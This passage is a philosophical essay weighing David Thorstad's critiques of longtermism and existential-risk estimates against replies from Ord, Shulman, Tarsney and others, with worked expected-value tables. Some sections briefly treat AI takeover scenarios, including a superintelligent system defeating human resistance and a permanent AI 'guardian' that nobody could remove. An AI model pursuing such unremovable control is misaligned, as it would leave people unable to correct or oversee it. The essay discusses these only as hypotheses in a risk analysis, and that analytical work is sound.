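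Growth can be a problem for the argument even if it eventually stops. Suppose each century is worth v for ten centuries, and then people spread through space and each century is worth a million v. Even with a 20% risk per century throughout, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 10,700v. Thorstad's best answer is that the expansion would have to begin soon to have this effect, and he doubts that it will.

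We might also reduce risk in later centuries, for instance by founding institutions that last. At a starting risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century would gain about 0.56v. Removing nine tenths would gain 45v, which is a lot, but still small for something so hard to achieve.

### A time of perils

Pessimists have a better option in the time of perils hypothesis, which many already accept. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad traces the phrase to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that civilizations learn to make world-altering technology before they learn to limit its use, and that only some survive this period.

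To model this, let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and q in every century after that. To benefit from the safe period, people have to survive all N dangerous centuries. Reducing this century's risk raises their chance of surviving it by f·r, and they have a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of surviving the rest. The safe future is worth about v/q. So

gain ≈ f·r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v/q.

(The exact formula adds a small amount, less than f·v, for the dangerous centuries themselves.)

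If f = 0.1, r = 0.2, q = 0.0001 and N = 2, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10,000v = 160v, compared with 0.1v when the risk stays at 20% forever. The next table uses other values for the length of the perilous period and the risk that follows it.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
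| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The gain from reducing the risk is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for a weekend and should do almost anything to survive it. The second is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

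A short time of perils also reverses the paper's main result. With N = 2 and q = 0.0001, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20v if that risk is 2% and 160v if it is 20%. In general, the value of removing a given fraction of the risk increases with r while r is below 1/N. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six and expects the danger to pass within five centuries can therefore consistently think that higher risk makes prevention more valuable. Given Thorstad's argument, they still have to defend the empirical claim that the danger will pass that soon.

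The claim that risk will fall needs defending because pessimists usually blame today's high risk on powerful new technology. Later technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

### Space, wealth and wisdom

Some hope that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, and pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered pandemics. A superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth would probably take over a small colony on Mars too. Settlements many light-years apart would be harder to reach, but building them would take millennia, and the time of perils has to be short.

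*Space settlement and the time of perils* criticizes this objection, though it shares the worry that existential risks seem to be proliferating and that humanity needs "a real game-changer". Settlement could greatly reduce the risk from disasters that strike each colony independently. If each of five colonies had a separate 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five in that century would be about 0.03%. But if a tenth of the 20% risk came from threats able to reach every colony, the chance of losing them all would stay above 2% however many colonies people built.

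Leopold Aschenbrenner has offered an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best for a time of perils. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Economists have suggested that pollution follows a similar path, rising as poor countries industrialize and falling once they are rich. Aschenbrenner's model makes existential risk depend on the output of consumer goods (C) and of safety (H):

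risk = constant × C^ε / H^β.

Here ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If they are equal, a tenfold increase in both consumption and safety leaves risk unchanged. But a rich society would move workers and researchers from consumption into safety, and under a range of assumptions the best allocation eventually drives risk toward zero. This gives people a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

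Thorstad objects that technology, rather than consumption, makes AI and engineered viruses dangerous, and that the model's results don't automatically carry over to risks driven by technology. Safety research can also create dangers. Learning to deflect asteroids, for example, would make it possible to steer one toward Earth. And the model describes what societies should do, while real governments tend to leave global problems to one another and plan only as far as the next election. This last objection seems the strongest, because pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on preventing extinction.

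Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord compares it to a young person who may grow more patient, prudent and cooperative. Thorstad finds this hope too vague to support a drop in risk of several orders of magnitude. At least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people. He estimates that uniting the world would multiply the number of people a government cares about by at most twenty, and so make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to it. A government's patience is also limited, because voters might reject one much more patient than they are.

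The calculation about unity puts an upper limit on how much more a united world would care, but it leaves out how much safer that world would be. Rival countries may all know that an arms race is dangerous and still be unable to stop it, whereas a single government could end it. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how humanity would reach such unity within a few centuries.

### A superintelligent guardian

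In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to people who worry about AI, which is that superintelligent AI might end the time of perils. If it didn't destroy or disempower humanity, it could detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. It could also keep doing so, since a machine can be copied and repaired, and its goals need not change from one generation to the next. Most of the danger would then fall around the time such AI arrived.

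Thorstad told Into AI Safety in 2025 that people often concede his other objections and then rely on this argument instead, saying they don't need the singularity hypothesis to worry about existential risk. But when he asks why the risk would later fall so far, they describe an AI that quickly becomes intelligent enough to remove every other danger. He thinks they need to explain where these powers come from, and that in practice the powers are "coming from a singularity story".

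Thorstad's paper on that hypothesis helps explain the connection. In Bostrom's scenario, one project improves so quickly that nobody can catch up, and its AI becomes a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Thorstad thinks slower progress would make a hostile takeover harder, but it would also make a benevolent guardian less likely.

Thorstad overstates how much the argument depends on explosive growth. A perilous period of two centuries is short enough to give the 160v in the table. If some measure of AI capability doubled every ten years, without ever speeding up, it would increase about a millionfold in that time. The argument requires extremely capable AI within a few centuries, not within days or months of the first self-improving system. Thorstad could reply that progress will run into diminishing returns long before then. He could also say that several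 powerful AI systems would have to cooperate, which raises the problem of unity again.

Many pessimists already assume that a superintelligent system would have the necessary powers. If they put the risk from AI at 10% because such a system could defeat all human resistance, they can hardly deny that a friendly one could stop a terrorist armed with a virus. Someone who rejects both claims, as Thorstad does, has less reason to be a pessimist.

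These pessimists still have to show that the guardian would be reliable for an extremely long time. A later risk of 0.01% per century means that the guardian fails about once in a million years. If it failed once in ten thousand years, the later risk would be 1% per century and the gain would drop from 160v to 1.6v. People would also have to be content with the arrangement, because a guardian that nobody could ever remove might be a permanent loss of control.

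### How likely lasting safety has to be

Defenders don't have to be sure that any of this will happen. In a 2022 comment, Carl Shulman, who has long worked on risks from AI, listed reasons to expect lasting safety, some of which *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces. They include cheap local production that could restart after a disaster, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and AI police that could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach such a stable state, and that the argument from constant risk works only if we are more than 99% sure humanity won't.

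Shulman disputes the premise that risk stays constant. Expected value makes this a powerful reply, for example if we give some probability to a time of perils that lasts two centuries and is followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expect a risk of 20% forever.

| Probability of a short time of perils | Gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80v |
| 10% | 16v |
| 1% | 1.7v |
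| One in a million | 0.1v |

A modest probability restores much of the value, but a tiny one restores almost nothing in this version. The result also depends on how safe the later period is. If humanity would last a billion years on average once it was safe, even a 1% probability would give a gain of about 1,600v.

Other critics make the same point. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad has to assume there is almost no chance of future risk being near zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. It also questions the level of risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's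 rate and 10,000 at Ng's rate of 0.01%. If we find the two equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, which matches a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

However, uncertainty about the level of risk is not enough by itself to produce a large gain. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The expected value of the future is then about 5,000v, almost all of it from the low-risk case. But removing a tenth of this century's risk still gains only 0.1v in either case. A tenth of the risk is a larger reduction when risk is high, but the future it protects is proportionally less valuable. A large gain requires a substantial chance that risk is high now *and* low later. Shulman's list gives reasons to expect that combination, but Beckstead's remark about overconfidence does not.

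Thorstad doubts that the combination deserves even a modest probability. The risk has been rising, and it would have to fall by several orders of magnitude and then stay low almost indefinitely. He would give that very little credence without a good argument. Less complete safety would also be worth much less. If the later risk were usually 0.01% but returned to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the gain in the two-century case would fall from 160v to about 8v.

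### When risk declines gradually

The time of perils model assumes that risk stays at its peak and then suddenly drops. Extended versions let risk change from century to century, which weakens one of Thorstad's two conditions, that the danger must end soon.

Suppose that risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each century until it reaches 0.01%, which takes more than 70 centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 30v, because most of the danger comes early and humanity has a 12% chance of surviving the whole decline. In the model with a sudden drop, the same cut is worth only about 0.1v if the perilous period lasts that long.

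The other condition, a very low final risk, is still necessary. If risk stopped falling at 1%, the gain would be only about 0.5v. So a defender doesn't need AI or anything else to reduce risk suddenly, but does need a reason for risk to keep falling as technology becomes more powerful. Aschenbrenner's model provides one if rich societies spend enough on safety and that spending works against dangers such as AI.

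## Whether the number of future people settles today's priorities

How much it is worth to survive this century depends on how many people would live afterward, and some longtermists think that number is large enough to settle what we should do now. Bostrom published the best-known calculation in 2013. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which he called conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. That is 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If we lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8), we save on average

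10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million.

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; final version in *Ethics*, 2024) finds three errors in calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. People who make these calculations confuse the risk over all of time with the risk in one period, ignore background risk (the existential risk that remains after someone has reduced one particular danger), and assume that population will grow to fill the available resources.

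In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, Ord objected to the word "mistakes" because Thorstad disputes only the empirical assumptions that people put into the moral arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself. That seems right, so the question is how likely those assumptions are to be true.

### A billion years without a catastrophe

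If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity survives a billion years, or ten million centuries, with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000. For even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's paper gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, about a hundred thousand times higher.

Thorstad concludes that the reduction in existential risk that Bostrom presents as tiny is enormous, because 10^16 future people can exist only if risk falls that far and stays that low. He doubts that anyone alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now.

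Ord replied that the work we fund today only has to get humanity through the present danger, because something else may cause that fall in risk later. He thought even a one in a million chance of the world becoming safe would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and his own estimate was much higher. He pointed out that the nautilus, a shelled sea creature, has been around for 500 million years. But the nautilus never had to survive its own technology, so its survival is weak evidence about our chances.

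We can work out how large the chance of safety has to be. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a million dollars lowers the risk by 10^-8 if spent on AI safety and saves 250 lives if spent on bednets. With Bostrom's population of a billion, the reduction in risk is worth the following.

| What happens after this century | Lives saved by a reduction of 10^-8 |
|---|---|
| Humanity is certain to last a billion years | 100 million |
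| There is a 1% chance of that, and otherwise a 20% risk in every century | 1 million |
| There is a one in a million chance of that, and otherwise a 20% risk | 150 |
| There is certain to be a 20% risk in every century | 50 |

Bednets do more good than AI safety if the high risk is certain to continue, or if the chance of a great fall in risk is Ord's one in a million. At two in a million they do equal good, and at any higher chance AI safety does more. So Thorstad is right that Bostrom's hundred million depends on a great fall in risk, and Ord is right that we need only a very small chance of one. To judge how likely that fall is, we need the arguments about a time of perils.

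They agree about how hard it would be to stay safe. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. No generation can punish a later one for carelessness. Ord praised this part of the paper. He suggests a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a share of a limited budget of existential risk.

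### Other ways to die out

Thorstad's example of ignored background risk is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of protecting humanity from engineered diseases. They assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by a relative 1%, and that if humanity avoided extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. But if something else is likely to kill everyone long before then, preventing a plague gains much less than a million years.

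Let r be the total risk per century and b the part that comes from biology. Ten billion people live 10^12 years of life in a century. If the spending cuts b by 1% in every future century, it adds about

10^12 × 0.01b / r² years of life.

If it cuts b only in this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r. The next table uses the middle of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of b, 0.005–0.014% per century.

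| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own | $18–50 |
| Total risk 20%, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk 20%, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk 1%, biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800–5,000 |

Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these figures biosecurity goes from being more cost-effective than those charities to less. But with the highest of the three estimates of b and a total risk of 1%, a year of life costs $50 or less even after both corrections.

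Ord again answered that we don't know the risk will stay high. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus adds 1.25 million years to humanity's average future, which is more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie originally assumed.

Ord was more interested in a point Thorstad makes in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk and the length of the future separately and multiply them, but a dangerous world is also likely to have a short future. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the biological risk is 2% and 10^12 years of life are at stake. In the other, the risk is 0.01% and 10^16 years are at stake. Averaging each quantity before multiplying gives an expected loss about a hundred times too large. Ord wished that Thorstad had developed this point, and it does look more like a real mistake than the other three.

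### Fewer people than the Earth could hold

Longtermists usually estimate the number of future people by multiplying how many people a region can support by how long people might live there. MacAskill gets 5 × 10^16 for Earth this way, and he pictures them as five million stick figures, each representing ten billion people.

Falling birth rates could make the number of future people much smaller. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. If each generation is four fifths the size of the one before, all later generations together add up to only four times the present one. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears assumed that the world settles at 1.66 births per woman and found that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. At 1.8 births, the total is about 30 billion. These estimates would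 reduce the five million stick figures MacAskill uses to represent future people to two or three.

This is a severe correction. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, if 30 billion people are still to come, a million dollars spent on AI safety saves 300 of them, while the same amount spent on bednets saves 250 people. If 20 billion are still to come, the AI safety spending saves only 200, fewer than bednets do.

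Thorstad considers two ways the trend might reverse. Groups that have many children could make up a growing share of the population, but birth rates are falling in those groups too, and children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines and disposable diapers didn't stop the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population in 2200, but they seem a much weaker basis for forecasting the next million years, since nobody has seen how people respond when their numbers keep shrinking for centuries.

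Ord thinks the assumption that population fills the available space is crude but better than projecting current birth rates over millions of years. He would add a scenario in which population collapses for good, but expects it to change little, because a 50% chance of collapse only halves the average. Thorstad himself mentions digital minds as an exception. People could program them to value expansion, which might bring them much closer than humans to filling the available space.

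The demographic argument also doesn't justify moving all the money back to bednets, because there are other ways to influence the distant future besides preventing extinction. If so few people are still to be born, raising the birth rate could matter at least as much. Preventing wars and famines in the coming decades could also change the number of future lives, by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the effect of preventing extinction.

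### Shedding zeros

When Thorstad gives a reason to doubt that the future will be vast, his opponents have so far replied that a small chance of a vast future is enough. Bentham's Bulldog makes this the main argument of *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would live to reach it after avoiding one catastrophe, the value of avoiding that catastrophe falls by a factor of a hundred. This removes only two zeros from a number that may have thirty or fifty.

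Other philosophers also find such replies persuasive. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complained that academic critics, including Thorstad, give too little weight to the chance that their models are wrong. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson cites Thorstad's arguments for expecting a smaller future and calls a 2023 reply by Chappell persuasive.

Thorstad said on the Bio(un)ethical podcast that he calls his strategy of combining many modest objections "shedding zeros". Longtermists say their projects are ten or fifteen orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, and he wants to remove those zeros a few at a time. If longtermists grant an objection but keep a 1% chance that it is wrong, this removes two zeros from their estimate, and each further objection they answer this way removes two more.

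The more future people longtermists assume, the more such answers they can accept and keep their conclusion. The next table again compares spending a million dollars on AI safety with spending it on bednets, which would save 250 lives.

| People still to live if all goes well | Lives saved before any discount | Discounts to 1% before bednets win |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^6 | 2 |
| 10^16 | 10^8 | 3 |
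| 10^24 | 10^16 | 7 |
| 10^52 | 10^44 | 21 |

Thorstad's strategy works well against the two smaller estimates of the future population. Assigning a 1% probability each to lasting safety, a population that doesn't shrink, and AI safety donations working as donors hope reduces Bostrom's 10^16 to 10^10, roughly the number of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill prefer 10^24, which would take seven such discounts to reduce that far, and Thorstad has not clearly found that many. Bostrom's other figure, 10^52, is too large for the strategy to offset.

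We can multiply the discounts like this only if the objections are independent, and they may not be. If people build a superintelligent AI that does what they want, it might both make the world safe and fill it with digital minds, so one event would answer two objections. The combined discount would then be a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

Thorstad also appeals to errors nobody has found yet, arguing that if longtermists missed three important factors, they have probably missed more. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) points out that the missing factors could also make the future larger, and that Thorstad has probably spent less effort looking for factors of that kind.

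### Where fanaticism comes in

Tarsney worked out this kind of reply in the most detail in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares spending a million dollars on public health programs, which would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk, for which he deliberately chooses pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is half a million times higher.

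After those thousand years, people either spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light or stay on Earth. Each year there is some chance that an event cancels the effect of the money. Humanity might die out after all, or, if it had already died out, another civilization might take its place. The table shows how many times as much good the million dollars does if spent on existential risk instead of public health.

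| Yearly chance of such an event | People settle other stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle the stars, reducing existential risk is the better choice once the yearly risk is below about 0.0135%, or 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on a new planet for about a thousand years before it became crowded enough for them to move on. Under that assumption, the risk has to be below about 0.14% per century. If people stay on Earth, reducing existential risk is almost never the better choice on these pessimistic numbers.

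But Tarsney thinks we should weight the rows and columns by their probability rather than choose one of each. Suppose we give a one in a thousand chance to settling the stars, and then a one in a thousand chance to a yearly risk of one in a million or less. The chance of both is one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million is 47, so reducing existential risk is still 47 times as good. If we also allow a one in a million chance that advanced civilizations build computers around stars and run vast numbers of happy digital minds on them, the figure rises above a billion.

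The table shows why small chances matter so much here. Between the second and third rows, the risk falls by a factor of ten and the value rises by a factor of ten thousand, because people have ten times as long to spread in three dimensions. To offset this, a critic has to claim that the safer world is at least ten thousand times less likely. One reviewer of the paper suggested a probability as low as 10^-1000 for the digital minds. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it. I agree, since a person would have to be nearly infallible to justify that much confidence about the distant future.

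So longtermism survives, but Tarsney is uneasy because recommending a purchase for such a small chance of success is close to fanaticism. In the case that gave 47, the chance that the money does the good that justifies spending it is about 2 × 10^-14 times one in a million, or one in 50 quintillion.

Tarsney measures how fanatical a choice is by removing the very best and very worst outcomes and checking when the recommendation changes. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a total probability of 10^-18 may be enough to make public health the better choice. On more optimistic assumptions, that total would have to be 10^-8 or more. Someone who expects safety work to be effective and space settlement to be likely is therefore much less fanatical than someone who relies on a long series of 1% chances. Longtermists make their position more fanatical each time they answer an objection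 by falling back on a small probability.

Tarsney has also looked for a principled way to ignore small probabilities. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) starts from our great uncertainty about how much good there is in the universe, whatever we do. It considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. On this approach, we may ignore the small chance if it is below a threshold, which falls as our background uncertainty grows. If that uncertainty is on the scale of a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a billion.

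A donor with $4,000 could save one life through bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the same money would lower the risk from AI by 4 × 10^-11. This is below the threshold, so the donor may choose bednets. But the figure of a billion lives is meant as a minimum for the uncertainty, and if the uncertainty were more than 25 times larger, the donor would have to choose AI safety. Tarsney suspects the uncertainty is large enough, but he considers such cases borderline.

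Ord gave Thorstad similar advice. He thought a better criticism would accept the estimates as roughly right on average and ask whether we should trust averages that come mostly from unlikely extremes. Thorstad can't easily take this advice because he is sympathetic to fanaticism, so he has to win the argument over the numbers, where his opponents are strongest. His arguments may be more useful to people who reject fanaticism, since each tenfold cut he makes to the estimates brings the case for longtermism closer to depending on probabilities they would ignore.

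Infinite value also creates a problem for fanatics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is some chance that the future contains infinite value, which would make reducing existential risk infinitely good. But there is also some chance that a child saved by a bednet will help bring about that infinite value. Both choices then have infinite expected value, so we can no longer use expected value to decide which is better.

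### How many decisions the far future settles

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad grants that the far future may sometimes determine which option is best, and asks how often this happens. He gives three reasons to think that the best option is rarely one whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of anything else we could do.

He calls the first one rapid diminution. Very large effects on the future may be so unlikely that they add little to an action's expected value. If the long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is under one in a million, and the chance of saving billions is effectively zero. As evidence, he cites research on how long the effects of historical events last. Half a century after American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the worst-hit areas did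 not differ measurably from others in population or poverty. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their prewar populations by the mid-1950s.

The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on Mathers's post, doubted that last example. If the bombs set the two cities back ten years on the same growth path, the cities would regain their old populations, but at every later date they would still be smaller than if they had not been bombed.

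The second reason is washing out, where possible good and bad effects cancel out. A driver might run over the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent. Even now, we can't tell whether the Roman destruction of Carthage was good for us. Few people have tested forecasts over more than 20 or 30 years, and the results of those tests are mixed. When forecasts are this unreliable, Thorstad thinks we should stay close to our starting assumption that good and bad effects are about equally likely.

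Third, we may not know about the best options. Thorstad imagines a case in which treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. Someone with $5,000 to give cannot find those children and is choosing among half a dozen charities. If actions with huge long-term benefits are rare, a short list of charities probably won't contain one.

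These arguments are convincing about most of what people do, but less so about extinction. Because extinction is permanent, the effects of preventing it don't fade the way the effects of bombing did. Thorstad accepts this for the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects funded by the United States Congress in the 1990s. For $70 million, astronomers found about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometer wide. None of the three problems applies to the survey, because astronomers understood the danger, could predict orbits far ahead, and knew what to do.

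Thorstad supposes that such an asteroid hits Earth once in 6,000 centuries and that the chance of extinction is then one in a million. If 10^13 people are still to live, he says, the survey saved lives for about $7 each. But this seems to leave out how rare the impacts are. With all his figures included, the survey saves

10^13 × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives,

at about $42,000 each. It does better than bednets only if more than about 10^14 people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill are more optimistic and put the cost of early asteroid detection at 14 cents per life.

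### The asteroid argument

Trammell thinks that Thorstad's concession about asteroids gives away the whole argument. He wrote that every important argument in Thorstad's papers on longtermism "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written", and gave *The scope of longtermism* as his example. The earlier refutation is in Greaves and MacAskill's paper, and Trammell summarizes it like this:

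1. The best charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programs, are the best way to do good in the short term.
2. A donation to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support the search for dangerous asteroids, does more than twice as much good in the long term as those charities do in the short term.
3. So whenever someone is deciding where to give a dollar, the best option does most of its good in the long term.

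The small or unpredictable effects of most actions don't undermine this argument, because it requires only one good option that we know about, and anyone with a dollar can choose it. Thorstad discusses what Congress should have done in the 1990s but never asks what a donor should do today.

Others in the discussion replied that longtermists mostly don't fund asteroid monitoring. Thorstad notes that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk this century. One participant accused Trammell of defending AI work with an argument about something much easier to defend, and asked why longtermists don't give their own money to asteroid monitoring if the argument is sound. Trammell answered that longtermists think other projects are even better. Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids to persuade people who distrust estimates about AI, and Trammell was defending only their claim about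 the scope of longtermism.

Trammell is right about that claim. To reject the conclusion, Thorstad has to reject one of the premises, and *The scope of longtermism* doesn't. Another participant did, arguing that astronomers may have already found most of the dangerous asteroids, so another dollar would achieve little, and that if AI will soon either destroy humanity or protect it from asteroids, the search matters only until then. If that happens in 30 years and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, a search that would have protected people for a century keeps 27% of its value. That reduction is enough to reverse an advantage of two to one, but not one of a thousand to one. Trammell called these objections reasonable and repeated that Thorstad's paper doesn't make them.

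Thorstad's *Ethics* article gives him a way to reject the second premise. If only 30 billion people are still to be born, the Space Guard Survey saves five of them on average, at $14 million each. He mentions this kind of objection in *The scope of longtermism* but sets it aside for the sake of argument. If he used it, he would have to return to the dispute about small chances, because on his own figures a one in ten billion chance of 10^24 future people is enough to make the survey about as good as bednets. The survey also had only about a one in six billion chance of preventing extinction, so even this well-understood case depends on how we treat tiny probabilities.

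Asteroids and AI differ most in whether we know which actions help. Finding an asteroid almost certainly doesn't make it more dangerous. For AI, Thorstad gives the example of OpenAI, which effective altruists funded with at least $30 million, hoping to make the industry more careful. Some of them now fear that they helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems. He adds that the AI industry is so rich that even wealthy donors can hardly slow it down, and that lobbying for limits on chip exports may have worsened relations between the United States and China.

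Appealing to the number of future people is least effective against the part of Thorstad's case that concerns whether an intervention helps or harms. Suppose a grant has a 55% chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if we were sure it helped. At 50.5% and 49.5%, it is a hundredth. A large enough future can make up for reductions of this size. But if we have no idea which outcome is more likely, the expected value is zero, and a larger future doesn't help, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Anyone who justifies AI safety work by the number of future people therefore also needs evidence that the particular work is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

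## Objections to the ethics and priorities behind AI risk work

Thorstad disputes how many people will live in the future but is sympathetic to the view that more happy people make a better world. Some other critics of longtermism reject that view, and some reject ranking causes by adding up welfare. A third group argues that even if AI could cause extinction, the harm it is doing now should come first.

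### Whether adding happy people makes the world better

*The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya's 2022 review of MacAskill's book, gives an example of the reasoning Setiya opposes. If humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its present population, 8 trillion more people will live. Lowering the probability of early extinction by one in a million would then save 8 million lives on average, so it seems better than saving a million people today.

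1. This calculation treats every additional happy life as making the world better.
2. But adding people whose lives are good enough does not, in itself, make the world better or worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality.
3. So the number of people who might live is not a reason to put extinction first.

If we leave out the 8 trillion future lives, the same reduction in risk protects only the 8 billion people alive now. That is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, so saving a million people today is far better. Setiya still thinks we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics, nuclear war and bad values becoming permanent.

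In a standard argument against neutrality, a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If each life is exactly as good as no child, the two lives must be equally good, which is false. Setiya answers that having a child is "on a par" with not having one, a looser relation than equality. For instance, two careers can be on a par, and raising the salary in one slightly need not make it the better choice.

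Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that parity works this way, but argues in *Puzzles for Everyone* that neutrality has worse implications than the view it replaces. Neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people alive today could make up for the end of humanity. He adds that nobody is neutral about extra happy years within a single life. One commenter replied that, under neutrality, we should let humanity end only if nobody wants it to continue, and people have many reasons to want that.

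Both views have implications that are hard to accept, so this exchange does not settle the matter. The answer matters because many of the views that count possible future people give us a strong extra reason to prevent extinction, as Elliott Thornley notes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. MacAskill thinks neutrality would weaken the case for preventing extinction but not the case for making the future better for whoever lives in it. That distinction matters for AI because a takeover might leave people alive but badly off for a very long time.

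### Longtermism as an outlook

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls Setiya's review insightful but not critical enough, because he treats longtermism as a set of ideas and overlooks how the movement uses its money and influence.

1. To know what is right, we have to understand injustice, which requires knowing the history and institutions that produce it.
2. Longtermists compare outcomes by adding up welfare from a detached "god's eye" position that leaves this knowledge out.
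3. So their calculations cannot tell us what is right.

If Crary is right, Setiya and MacAskill should stop debating neutrality, because the abstract question has no meaningful answer. She also rejects Peter Singer's proposal that effective altruists return to helping people alive today, because they would still be using the method she objects to.

Crary's main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. Crary objects that this ranking makes deaths that are already happening, many of them among Indigenous and other nonwhite people, seem unimportant. She also notes that Ord expects environmental damage to raise the risk of extinction indirectly, by causing political instability, and asks why an indirect cause should matter less. She thinks longtermism attracts rich donors because it casts them as saviors and does not question how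 they got rich.

Effective altruists reply that their method can take account of injustice and the work of social movements. Crary denies this, but her question about indirect causes is a good one even on longtermist assumptions. Her argument is weaker against concern about AI, because we do not need a god's eye view to see that killing everyone would be terrible, and donors' reasons for liking an idea are little evidence of whether it is true.

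In the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Émile Torres recalled that effective altruism grew out of Singer's argument for helping distant strangers, and said that around 15,000 children die of hunger-related illnesses each day. Crary credits Torres with drawing attention to what longtermism might permit. If trillions of lives are at stake, a slightly better chance of survival outweighs millions of deaths. If a large enough benefit also justifies any means, longtermists should be willing to cause those deaths. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, another review of MacAskill's book, warns that radical longtermism could be extremely dangerous if powerful people took it literally.

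Longtermists can reject the premise about means, as MacAskill does. He holds that some acts are wrong even when they serve a good end. Crary thinks such limits offer few safeguards, and people who believe the stakes are enormous may indeed find reasons to ignore them. But someone who thought AI was about to kill 8 billion people might be just as tempted to do so, even if they weren't a longtermist.

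### Present harms first

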